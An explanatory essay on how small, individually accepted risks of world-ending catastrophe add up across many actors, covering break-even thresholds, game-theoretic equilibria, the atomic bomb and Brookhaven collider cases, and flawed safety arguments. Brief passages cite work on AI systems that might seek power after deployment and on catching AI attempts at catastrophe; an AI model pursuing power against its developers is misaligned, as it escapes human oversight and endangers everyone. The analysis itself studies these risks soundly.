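# When Several Actors Each Accept a Small Risk of Destroying the World

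## What is the problem, and how do small risks add up?

Some experiments and technologies carry a small chance of destroying the world but offer a large benefit to whoever goes ahead with them. A person, company or state may find a single gamble like this acceptable. But if many actors each accept a small risk, the combined risk to the world can be one that none of them would have accepted.

The post *Risk Contracts* proposed tradeable permits for endangering the world. In a 2016 discussion of it on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, a critic objected that nobody needs permits, because an actor can go ahead when the benefits outweigh the downsides. The post's author replied that this fails when there are many actors who cannot easily coordinate, and asked what would happen if each human's utility function made a 1/1000 risk of destroying the world "look reasonable" in return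 for "potential huge personal gains".

A utility function describes in numbers how much an actor values each possible outcome, from its own wealth to everyone's survival. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An actor who goes by expected value takes the gamble if this sum is higher than the value of declining. The break-even risk is the probability of disaster at which the two are equal.

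The statistically expected number of deaths can be far from the most likely number. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, made this point about experiments that might destroy the Earth. The most likely number of deaths from such an experiment is zero. The expected number is the probability of catastrophe times the population. With the six billion people alive when Kent wrote, a risk of about one in six billion amounts to one expected death, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 amounts to six million expected deaths.

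Ruin here means an outcome that destroys the world and that nobody can reverse. Arbital's *Absorbing barrier* describes the general idea of a state from which a system cannot recover, as when a poker player goes broke and has nothing left to play with. A private gain is a benefit that goes only to the actor who takes the risk and not to the others who bear it. The external cost is the part of the expected loss that falls on those others. In a gamble with the whole world, the external cost is nearly all of the loss, and an actor who weighs only its own death against its own profit ignores it. *On extinction risk, commons risk, and “natural” disasters* uses the term "commons risk" for dangers of this sort, which people recognise and take anyway.

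### A thousand independent gambles

Suppose that N actors each take one gamble, that every gamble has the same probability p of ending in ruin, and that the gambles are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. The world survives a single gamble with probability 1 − p. It has to survive every one of them, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so it comes through all N with probability (1 − p)^N. The combined risk, which is the probability that at least one of the actors causes ruin, is whatever remains:

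1 − (1 − p)^N

The same multiplication appears in *Universal Doomsday* (2013), where the N items are separate threats to a civilisation rather than separate actors. In the LessWrong question, 1,000 people each take a 1/1000 risk, so the world survives with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and the combined risk is about 63%. With 693 people, the combined risk is already about 50%.

| Number of actors | Combined risk if each runs 1/1000 | Risk each may run if the combined risk is to stay at one in a million |
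|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 693 | 50% | 1 in 693 million |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in a billion |
| 3,000 | 95% | 1 in 3 billion |

The last column reverses the formula. To keep a group's combined risk at R, each of its N members may run a risk of 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N), which is almost exactly R/N when R is small. A fixed total divided among members in this way is called a risk budget. With a total of one in a million, each of 1,000 actors gets about one in a billion, a million times less than the risk each had thought reasonable. Even if the group accepted a total risk of 1/1000, each of its thousand members would be limited to about one in a million.

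Probably no one could show that they had kept their risk within one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's risk estimate holds only if the expert's argument is sound, and that the estimate becomes suspect when the chance of a flawed argument is much larger than the estimated risk. If a safety analysis has a one in a thousand chance of resting on a bad theory, it cannot by itself establish that a risk is as low as one in a billion.

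Because chances of survival multiply, an actor's marginal risk (the amount it adds to the risk others already create) shrinks as others take more risk. If nobody else gambles, a 1/1000 gamble adds 0.1 percentage points to the combined risk. If 999 others gamble at the same odds, the world has only a 37% chance of surviving them, and the thousandth gamble adds just 0.037 percentage points. So recklessness in others makes an actor's own gamble look less dangerous, and one actor's caution does the most good when everybody else is cautious too. People do not find this intuitive. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) connect the mistakes people make in dividing resources among such risks with the fact that chances of survival multiply, whereas the payoffs in more familiar decisions add.

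### Risks that share a cause

The 63% figure depends heavily on the risks being independent, and often they aren't. Suppose physicists think there is a 1/1000 chance that a type of experiment can destroy the world, and suppose that if it can, it will do so the first time anyone runs it. Each laboratory that runs the experiment takes a 1/1000 risk. A thousand laboratories together also take a 1/1000 risk, because the experiment can destroy the world either in all of their laboratories or in none.

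Most cases probably lie between these two. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile, in which case each run has a 1% chance of ending it, and a 90% chance that the experiment is harmless. Each laboratory's run again has a 1/1000 chance of ending the world. The combined risk from a thousand runs is almost 10%, because that many runs would almost certainly end a fragile world. The individual risk is the same in all three versions, but the combined risk is 63%, 10% or 0.1%.

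In all of these cases, the combined risk is at least the largest individual risk and at most the sum of the individual risks. For the thousand actors, that sum is 100%, which they would reach only if no two of their failures could coincide. Adding the risks is therefore cautious, since it can overstate the danger but not understate it. The rules in *Risk Contracts* keep track of risk by subtracting it from a budget, with an exception for actions whose correlation is very high.

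When the risks overlap, a group can also learn from safe outcomes. In the fragile-world example, a hundred safe runs would lower the probability that the world is fragile from 10% to about 4%, so later laboratories would have reason to feel safer than earlier ones. With a thousand independent gambles at known odds, a hundred safe results would give no information about the next.

### Gambles repeated over time

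*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives the general formula. If N independent actors each have an annual probability P of ending civilisation, civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). For a given P, only the product of actors and years matters, so a thousand actors pose the same danger in one year as one actor does over a thousand years. If a hundred actors each have a 1/1000 chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance that it ends within a decade is 63%.

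Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, has used this reasoning in reverse. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord explained that natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes cannot amount to 1% a century, because humanity has lasted some 2,000 centuries and would have had very little chance of surviving that many 1% risks in a row. That chance is about two in a billion. Resource Insights' *Ruin is forever revisited* (2018) quotes the writer Nassim Taleb making a similar point about a single life. Someone who climbs mountains, rides a motorcycle, associates with gangsters and flies a small plane has a much shorter life expectancy, although none of these habits alone makes a meaningful difference.

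The critic in the LessWrong discussion, while objecting to budgets, gave a reason why an actor might keep taking risks. If you play Russian roulette once with a six-chambered revolver, you lose one sixth of your future in expectation. If you survive, you have your whole future again, so if it made sense to play the first time, it may make sense to play again. If you play seven times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, your chance of surviving is 28%. The critic objected that a budget that adds up the risks would count the seven pulls as a 7/6 chance of death, which is more than certainty, when the true figure is about 72%.

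The critic's arithmetic is right, and the post's author conceded it but thought the difference negligible for small probabilities. It is negligible only if the total is small too. For a thousand gambles at one in a billion, the sum is too high by less than one part in a million, but for a thousand gambles at 1/1000, it gives 100% instead of 63%. The critic's first observation also supports the opposite of what the critic used it to argue, because an actor who starts afresh after every survival faces the same attractive odds each time and never considers the accumulated danger.

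The formula can overstate the risk. *Safety Cases* (2024), a work on how developers might justify the safety of advanced AI systems, gives 1 − (1 − p)^n as the risk from n subsystems that might each cause a catastrophe, and calls the model naive. Part of the reason is that developers may notice a failed attempt and react. If they shut everything down at the first attempt they catch, catastrophe happens only when an attempt succeeds before any is caught. Suppose that each 1/1000 gamble also has a 3/1000 chance of a visible near miss, that the gambles come one after another, and that everyone stops for good at the first near miss. The combined risk for a thousand gambles then falls from 63% to about a quarter. This requires near misses that people can see, and a thousand actors who are all willing to stop when one of them has a near miss.

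### When the least careful actor decides the outcome

So far every actor has run the same risk, but real actors differ. For small probabilities, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* treats an actor with six times the baseline risk as equivalent to six baseline actors. In a group where 999 members each run a risk of one in a billion and one member runs a risk of one in a thousand, the careless member counts as a million careful ones. The combined risk is 0.1001%, and the 999 careful members together contribute about a thousandth of it, so the world would be hardly any safer if they gave up their activities altogether.

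This is starker for steps that one actor can take alone and nobody can undo. Once someone has published the design of a dangerous weapon, it no longer helps that everyone else who had it held back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed a group of people who could each take such a step alone and who all want only the common good. If each acts on a private judgement of whether the step is worth taking, it will happen more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse. EA Forum's *Unilateralist's curse* explains that the chance of a harmful step grows with the number of people who decide this way. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the step to be a good one, the chance that at least one person takes it is 41% with five people and 88% with twenty.

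Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the actors are purely altruistic, so harm comes only from honest error. The people in the LessWrong question also have private gains to consider, so they could all estimate the danger correctly and still go ahead.

### The problem of collective ruin

Siebe Rozendal (2020) named this situation in the blog post *The problem of collective ruin*. According to its machine-written catalogue abstract, the post starts from the gambler's ruin and extends it to many decision-makers, each of whom may choose an action with a low but not negligible risk of existential catastrophe. Rozendal had worked on comparing human extinction risks as a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2019, according to CSER's page *Siebe Rozendal*.

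The gambler's ruin is the result that a player with limited money who keeps betting can be headed for bankruptcy even when the bets are fair or favourable. In an extreme case, a player repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the money 60% of the time and loses it all otherwise. After ten rounds, the expected fortune is about six times the original, but the probability of having any money left is 0.6%. Each bet raises the expected value, yet almost every player ends up with nothing because a bankrupt player cannot recover.

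Some writers conclude that expected value is the wrong tool for gambles of this sort. A commenter on *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* disagreed, arguing that ordinary expected utility theory already covers them, because a risk-averse player, who values each extra gain less as the winnings grow, will stop betting in time. The commenter conceded that the same attitude, applied to saving lives, implies that additional lives count for less. Both views apply to a gambler who owns the bankroll. In Rozendal's version the bankroll is the world, all the players bet with it, and a player who quits is still exposed to everyone else's bets.

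The abstract compares the result to the prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons, two standard cases in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. A small example, which is not Rozendal's, shows how this happens. Suppose each actor values the world's survival at 100 and its own private gain from gambling at 1, and the gain is worthless if the world ends. A lone actor who takes a 1/1000 risk of ending the world has an expected value of 0.999 × 101, or about 100.9, against 100 for declining. Other actors' gambles shrink both figures in the same proportion, so gambling remains the better choice whatever the others do. If nine actors all gamble, each is still slightly better off than if none had, but if ten do, each is slightly worse off. If a thousand gamble, each has an expected value of about 37.1, and an actor who alone stopped would reduce its own to 36.8. Everyone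 gambling is therefore what game theorists call an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) notes that people can overcome an ordinary tragedy of the commons if they learn through experience to act together. He treats rare catastrophes as a distinct type of problem that people misperceive and mismanage. A fishing village can learn from years of declining catches, but nobody gets another chance after the world is destroyed.

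Rozendal advises against any action that could increase the risk of existential catastrophe unless it has obvious indirect benefits that outweigh the risk. If only benefits to the world count, this rule would stop all thousand people in the LessWrong question, because their huge gains would be purely personal. The rule is less effective against an actor who sincerely believes that a dangerous project will save the world, because that actor also judges whether the benefits are obvious.

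## When is a gamble with everyone's survival reasonable for one actor?

Whether a 1/1000 risk of ruin is worth running depends on how much the actor would gain and how much it would lose. Say that it gains g if it takes the gamble and the world survives, and loses L if the world ends. Declining changes nothing, so it counts as zero. If the gamble ends in ruin with probability p, its expected value to the actor is

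(1 − p)g − pL

This comes to zero when

p = g / (g + L)

which is the actor's break-even risk. An actor who goes by expected value takes the gamble at any lower risk and declines at any higher one. If the end of the world would be 999 times as bad for the actor as the gain would be good, the break-even risk is 1/1000. In the earlier example, where survival was worth 100 to each actor and the gain was worth 1, the break-even risk is 1/101, so a risk of 1/1000 was well within what each would accept.

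The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) reaches the same fraction for two rivals who might build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The fraction is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and it is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The post treats the 9 as a conservative choice, but a commenter pointed out that success might mean an individual decision-maker living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who believes that could consider the gain as large as the loss, and would then break even at 50%.

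### The same gamble from everyone's point of view

So far L covers only what the actor would lose. Suppose that 8 billion people would each lose L and that only the actor would gain anything. For all of them together, the break-even risk is g / (g + 8 billion × L). If the actor's own break-even risk is 1/1000, the combined one is about one in 8 trillion. The two differ by a factor of about 8 billion because the actor counts all of the gain but only one eight-billionth of the loss.

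Innovations usually benefit other people far more than the innovator. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in the postwar economy captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations. If the same holds for the gambler, the total gain is about 45 times the private one, and the social threshold rises to about one in 176 billion. That is still 176 million times stricter than the private threshold. In general, the ratio between the two thresholds is roughly the number of people at risk multiplied by the actor's share of the gains. The two thresholds are equal only when that share is as small as the actor's share of the loss.

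Present-day AI products follow the historical pattern. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50, which implies a benefit of $172 billion a year for US users. Worldwide consumer revenue was only about $14.2 billion in 2025. A later survey, reported on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, put the benefit at $183 billion by July 2026. Consumers get at least twelve times what they pay, but a multiple of 12 or 13 only reduces the gap from 8 billion to about 600 million.

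Adding up everyone's gains can also hide who gets them. In the March 2026 survey, the average benefit was about $1,500 a year. If a person treats their own death as a loss of $10 million (an illustrative figure), that benefit would justify an annual risk of about 1 in 6,700. But the median user wanted only $11.48 a month, which would justify a risk of about 1 in 73,000, and people who never use a chatbot gain little or nothing directly. A gamble could therefore pass a test based on totals even if most of the people exposed to it would turn it down.

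If the gains reached everybody equally, the social threshold would again equal the private one, g / (g + L). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers something close to this case, examining how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for the rapid growth that transformative AI might bring. If the planner discounts the future, counting later welfare for less than present welfare, faster growth now can outweigh extinction later, even when that extinction is certain. A planner who counted future generations in full would have a far larger L and would tolerate much less risk.

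### Why the recklessness of others changes nothing

In the earlier example, gambling was the better choice whatever the other actors did. The same reasoning applies to any simple gamble of this kind, so the others' behaviour never changes which choice is better.

Let S be the chance that no one else causes ruin, and let the actor's own risk be independent of theirs. If the actor declines, the world ends with probability 1 − S, and the actor's expected value is

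−(1 − S)L

If it gambles, the world survives only when the others and the actor all avoid causing ruin, which has probability S(1 − p). In that case the actor gains g, and otherwise it loses L:

S(1 − p)g − [1 − S(1 − p)]L

Subtracting the value of declining from the value of gambling leaves

S[(1 − p)g − pL]

The bracket is the expected value of the gamble for an actor who is alone in the world. S only scales that value, so whether S is 99% or 1%, the result is positive if p is below the break-even risk and negative if p is above it. Game theorists call a choice dominant when it is the better one whatever the others do, and gambling is dominant for any actor whose risk is below break-even. If somebody else destroys the world, the actor's choice makes no difference to its outcome. The actor therefore only needs to consider the cases in which the others do no harm, and in those cases it faces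 the same decision as an actor who is alone.

Now suppose several actors each face a 1/1000 risk and a gain of L/200. Their break-even risk is 1/201, about five times the risk they are running, so all of them gamble. The table gives the results as percentages of L, compared with a world where nobody gambles.

| Number who gamble | Expected change for each gambler | Expected change for each bystander | What a gambler would give up by stopping alone |
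|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40% | −0.10% | 0.40% |
| 4 | +0.10% | −0.40% | 0.40% |
| 5 | −0.0015% | −0.50% | 0.40% |
| 100 | −9.1% | −9.5% | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | −63.0% | −63.2% | 0.15% |

Each gamble is worth about 0.4% of L to the actor who takes it and harms every other person by about 0.1% of L. The harm from four other gambles roughly cancels an actor's gain from its own, so if five actors gamble, all five end up very slightly worse off than if none had. More generally, the number of gambling actors needed to leave them all worse off is roughly the break-even risk divided by the risk each one runs. If each actor's risk is only just below the break-even point, two are enough.

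The last column shows that an actor who stops alone always gives something up, even when there are a thousand gamblers. If the other 999 promised to stop, the actor would still gamble, unless they promised to stop only if it did too.

The row for four gamblers may be the more troubling one. Each of the four is better off than if nobody had gambled, so they have no selfish reason to agree to stop, but each of the 8 billion bystanders is worse off by 0.4% of L. An agreement that only the gamblers negotiate would leave out these losses.

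This analysis assumes that the actors aren't competing for a single prize. If they are, the effect can be worse. In the simple gamble, a larger L always lowers the break-even risk, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the size of the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision about when to move.

### When restraint does depend on the others

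In *You Only Die Once* (2003), the economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther study a closely related problem with a different answer. They consider cases in which one party's carelessness can ruin another, such as airlines deciding whether to screen bags for bombs and owners of networked computers deciding whether to protect them against viruses. Protection costs an amount c, which a party pays up front, whatever happens afterwards.

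The network version most resembles a gamble with everyone's survival, because a virus that enters through one computer can damage them all. Protecting a computer prevents a loss only if no other computer lets a virus in. So protection is worth p × S × L to its owner, where p is the chance that the owner's own computer would let a virus in, S is the chance that none of the others does, and L is the loss. The recklessness of others does change the decision here, because it lowers S, which shrinks the benefit of protection while the cost stays the same, and so makes carelessness more attractive.

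Their numerical example has three computers. Two each have a 10% chance of letting in a virus, the third has a 50% chance, and an infection costs each owner 1,000. For the owner of one of the safer computers, protection would be worth 100 if the other two were secure. With both unprotected, S is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, and protection is worth only 45, so the owner won't buy it for 85. If a regulator or a subsidy gets the third owner to install protection, it becomes worth 90 to each of the other two, and both buy it. One change of behaviour has moved the whole network from an equilibrium with no protection to one with full protection, which Heal and Kunreuther call tipping. If one of the two had to pay 95, there would be a cascade, in which that owner would buy protection only after the other had, when it would be worth 100.

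*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) found that when all agents are identical, a wide range of costs and risks gives two equilibria, one in which everyone invests in protection and one in which no one does. In a large network where no one has protection, an agent has almost no incentive to be the first to invest.

The simple gamble and the network differ in timing. In the simple gamble, an actor that holds back gives up g only if the world survives, since otherwise there would have been no gain. In the network, the owner pays for protection even if disaster follows. So an actor that gambles with the world but can enjoy the gain before any disaster is in a position like the computer owner's, and should hold back only if g is less than pSL.

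Suppose each of a thousand actors can gamble for an immediate gain of L/2000 at a 1/1000 risk of destroying the world. If all the others hold back, an actor's expected loss from gambling is twice the gain. But if 693 or more of the others gamble, the world has less than an even chance of surviving their gambles, so the expected loss from one more falls below the gain. Everyone holding back is an equilibrium, and so is everyone gambling, which carries a 63% risk of destroying the world. Assurances are useful in this case because an actor who trusts the others to hold back will want to hold back too.

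Which version fits a real case depends on the gain. A cure for ageing helps people only if the world survives, but salaries, sales and fame arrive early. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that developers might profit in the short term from an AI system even if it later seeks power in ways they did not intend. Early gains don't guarantee two equilibria, though. An actor with an immediate gain of L/200 and a risk of 1/1000 will gamble even if everyone else is perfectly careful. Heal and Kunreuther make the same point about firms whose dominant strategy is to go unprotected. Other firms can't tip them into protecting themselves by doing so first, so something outside the game, such as a tax, has to change their costs.

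Risks that share a cause can also produce two equilibria, one in which no laboratory runs the experiment and one in which they all do. The experiment described earlier has a 10% chance of being dangerous at all and, if it is dangerous, a 1% chance of ending the world on each run. A laboratory with a break-even risk of 1/2000 would refuse to run it alone, because the risk is 1/1000. But when others run it too, the laboratory's decision matters only if their runs turn out to be harmless, and the more harmless runs there are, the more likely it is that the experiment was never dangerous. Once 75 others are going to run it, the risk from the laboratory's own run, given that theirs are harmless, drops below 1/2000, and the laboratory joins in.

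Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, gives an example with two countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Each country thinks the probability of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, there is a strong case for rushing as well. If the rival will wait, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk and probably isn't worth it. Carlsmith adds that if each country's rush creates a further risk of its own, mutual restraint may be the only equilibrium. This agrees with the simple gamble, in which an actor whose risk is above its break-even point does better to decline whatever the others do. A prisoner's dilemma therefore arises more easily with small risks than with large ones, since self-interest alone will lead an actor to refuse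 a large enough risk.

### Carlsmith on the deployment of AI

In the 2021 report, Carlsmith argues that deploying an AI system that might seek power, which means letting it out of the laboratory to affect the world, could be rational for the developer and still very bad in expectation for society, because the developer's incentives don't reflect society's losses. He compares this to climate change, where emitters don't bear most of the harm from their emissions. A "less-than-fully altruistic actor" would accept a greater risk in return for profit or global power than humanity would, even before counting future generations.

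Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with climate change. An emitter hardly suffers from its own emissions, but a developer whose AI system takes over the world may die along with everyone else, possibly very soon. Similarly, everybody who works on a doomsday virus has a strong reason to keep it in the laboratory. In the formula, L is large, which should keep the break-even risk low.

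Carlsmith replies that any single deployment may add so little risk that even a large personal loss, multiplied by its small probability, does not deter the developer. These small risks then accumulate over time and across developers. Carlsmith also points out that people have often knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, ideology or scientific discovery.

Developers do bear some of the losses they impose on society. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and cancelled orders cost it tens of billions more. Drug companies compete hard to be first, yet drug safety has not generally collapsed, which Carlsmith suggests may be because of market pressure, regulation and liability. These examples are good reasons not to predict an industry's behaviour from a formula alone. But they involve accidents that customers, courts and regulators survived and could respond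 to. They apply to an accident that destroys the world only to the extent that precautions against ordinary accidents would also prevent it.

### Would a decent actor refuse?

One objection is that most people are not this selfish. A decent actor would count everyone's loss, so its threshold would match society's.

The objection is stronger than it may look, because even slight concern for others can be enough to make an actor refuse. If one of the five actors with a 1/1000 risk and a gain of L/200 counted the deaths of everyone else on Earth, taken together, as only four times as bad as its own death, its total loss would be 5L and it would refuse. A parent who valued the lives of a partner and three children each as highly as their own would refuse for the family's sake alone, unless the family shared in the gain. If an actor whose private threshold is 1/1000 gave each stranger only a millionth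 of the weight it gives itself, its threshold would fall to about one in 8 million. An actor who accepts a 1/1000 risk for a purely private gain of this size must either care almost nothing about other people or have failed to think about them.

But a decent actor counts other people's gains as well. If it believes that its project will bring every person a benefit worth L/200, its break-even risk rises back to 1/201, the same as the selfish actor's. Concern for others then offers no protection if the actor has overestimated the benefits.

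Altruists can also duplicate one another's work. Suppose five of them set out to develop the same cure, worth L/200 to every person alive, and each project carries a 1/1000 risk of ruin. One success would be enough for everyone. If each altruist judges its own project as if it were the only one, all five go ahead, and the expected change for each person on Earth is slightly negative, as the table's row for five gamblers shows. Altruists who knew about one another's projects, and trusted one another to finish them, would run only one.

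People also care about both themselves and others. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that no private firm should ever be able to endanger all of humanity, and that the benefits of advanced AI did not currently justify the risk of anyone, including Anthropic, building superintelligence, but took the job anyway. When a commenter objected to safety staff holding shares in the company, Carlsmith agreed that this created a real conflict of interest, because a decision in favour of safety could cost shareholders a lot of money, but planned to accept the shares for the time being. The reasons included the good that donations could do, as well as financial security and helping family: "I care about both altruistic and non-altruistic values". One employee's choice is not a gamble with the world, but if someone who has thought about the problem this carefully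 gives weight to private gain, it would be unwise to assume that every founder, investor and head of state gives it none.

Nearly every actor would have to be decent enough to decline. Carlsmith (2021) argues that as more actors become able to build dangerous systems, it becomes more likely that some will be overconfident, tolerant of risk or indifferent to the harm. If four of the five actors in the table are decent and decline, the fifth still gambles. It now has an expected gain of 0.4% of L, where before it would have had a tiny loss. Everyone else on Earth, including the four who declined, bears a 1/1000 risk of ruin and gains nothing.

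## How far apart are the risks that people call acceptable?

The risks of ruin that people say they would accept differ by a factor of about 10^22. The strictest limit, proposed for physics experiments, is one in 10^22 per year. The loosest comes from a calculation that people alive today would gain life expectancy from superintelligence even if the risk of extinction were almost 97%. Some of this gap reflects different values, but much of it comes from different assumptions about who would benefit and by how much.

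### The first atomic bomb

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion could set off an unstoppable chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. In a 1959 article, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, told her he had decided to stop the tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved to be more than three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower. Adrian Kent discusses Buck's article in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

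It is hard to see what calculation this could have been. The Los Alamos report on the question argued from well-established physics that the reaction would not spread. It left a "distant probability" that the real process was more complicated than the analysis allowed, but gave no figure for the risk. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about Compton's number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still takes the number as evidence of the risk Compton would have tolerated, since Compton apparently never corrected the article.

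Compton also wrote, in the 1956 memoir *Atomic Quest*, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending the human race. Yet his limit of three in a million allowed some risk, and it means that he thought extinction about 330,000 times as bad as going without the bomb. With the world population of the time, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. The limit may not seem reckless if the bomb was needed to defeat Hitler, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the first test in July 1945.

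### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999, some members of the public worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might destroy the Earth. They mainly feared strange matter, a hypothetical material containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strange matter is stable, and if a collision produced a small lump of it with a negative charge, the lump might attract atomic nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and grow until it consumed the planet. Physicists had convincing theoretical reasons to think this impossible.

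They also argued from observation. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the history of the universe, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Two groups of physicists, Busza and colleagues and Dar and colleagues, used these facts to calculate upper bounds on the risk from ten years of collisions, under more and less cautious assumptions. The last column shows the maximum expected number of deaths under each bound, for a population of six billion.

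| Calculation | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, first version | 1 in 5 billion | 1.2 |
| | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |
| | 1 in 5,000 | 1.2 million |
| Busza and colleagues, revised version | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| | 1 in 50,000 | 120,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, fast destruction | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

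The first version of the Busza paper described even the bounds of 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their main bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the bound allows up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

After Kent criticised these statements, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions, said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. As Kent understood it, the US government had already authorised the experiments based on the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in October 2002.

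A bound is only an upper limit, and the true risk may have been zero, as current theory implies. But Kent argues that if a bound is supposed to be enough reassurance by itself, people should be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as large as the bound allows. Since people are normally averse to risk, he considers a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone to be at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. He thinks that clearly nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would set the limit below ten or so. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

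Kent derives his own limit from British rules on nuclear waste. These required the operators of a disposal site to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. A typical accident covered by the rules would kill fewer than ten people. If one in a million per year is the most risk that anyone may impose on about five people, the equivalent limit for six billion people is about a billion times lower, or one in 10^15 per year.

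This counts only people already alive. Kent supposes the Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century. That is 10^17 lives, or ten million times the present population, and counting them all equally lowers the limit to one in 10^22 per year. He admits this step is controversial.

He also finds it unsatisfactory that the decision was made "according to the personal risk criteria of those who are consulted", because those people may not think about risk as the public does, or as experts in risk analysis do. He wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and experts with no stake in the experiment to debate whether it meets them, neither of which happened with Compton's three in a million.

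### Is a new risk acceptable if it is smaller than existing ones?

Some people told Kent that his limits ignore the benefits of taking a risk. He partly agrees, and allows that a cost-benefit analysis might justify a looser limit than one in 10^15. But then the collider's defenders should have argued that its benefits were worth the risk, instead of arguing that the risk was negligible. His comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for the benefits, because he doubts that anyone would have sacrificed 120 people for the collider's results.

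Others said that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent thinks it is too early to assume this, because more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could probably have tightened the Brookhaven bounds a great deal. If no one could apply the limits consistently, society could reconsider them. Another objection was that people happily shorten their own lives for risky pleasures, so perhaps humanity should too. Kent replies that the number of lives lost is the most widely agreed measure of harm. Risky pleasures such as mountaineering also mostly endanger the people who choose them.

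The objection that seems to have persuaded the most people is that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. A common version is the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once every 100 million years and might well cause human extinction, so the natural risk is between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. An experiment passes if its annual risk is below one in a billion. The main bound from Dar and colleagues works out at two in a billion per year, so it would not quite have been enough on its own.

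Kent finds the test unconvincing. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for pointing out that they would all have died of natural causes eventually. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so they may not have to live with the natural risk.

The test has another weakness when there are many actors, because it considers each risk separately. A thousand independent experiments, each with an annual risk of just under one in a billion, could all pass even though their combined annual risk was almost one in a million. Some people use a looser version, which compares a new risk with all existing risks, including those created by humans. Each risk that passes then raises the limit for the next one. If each new risk could be as large as all the earlier ones combined, about thirty would raise the annual risk from one in a billion to more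 than 50%.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Kent's limits are far lower than the chance that a safety analysis contains a mistake. Ord and colleagues put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

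A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The paper by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps to reach its conclusion, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

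That paper had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that if collisions could destroy planets, observers would exist only on planets that had happened to survive, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they found that the risk was still below one in 10^12 per year.

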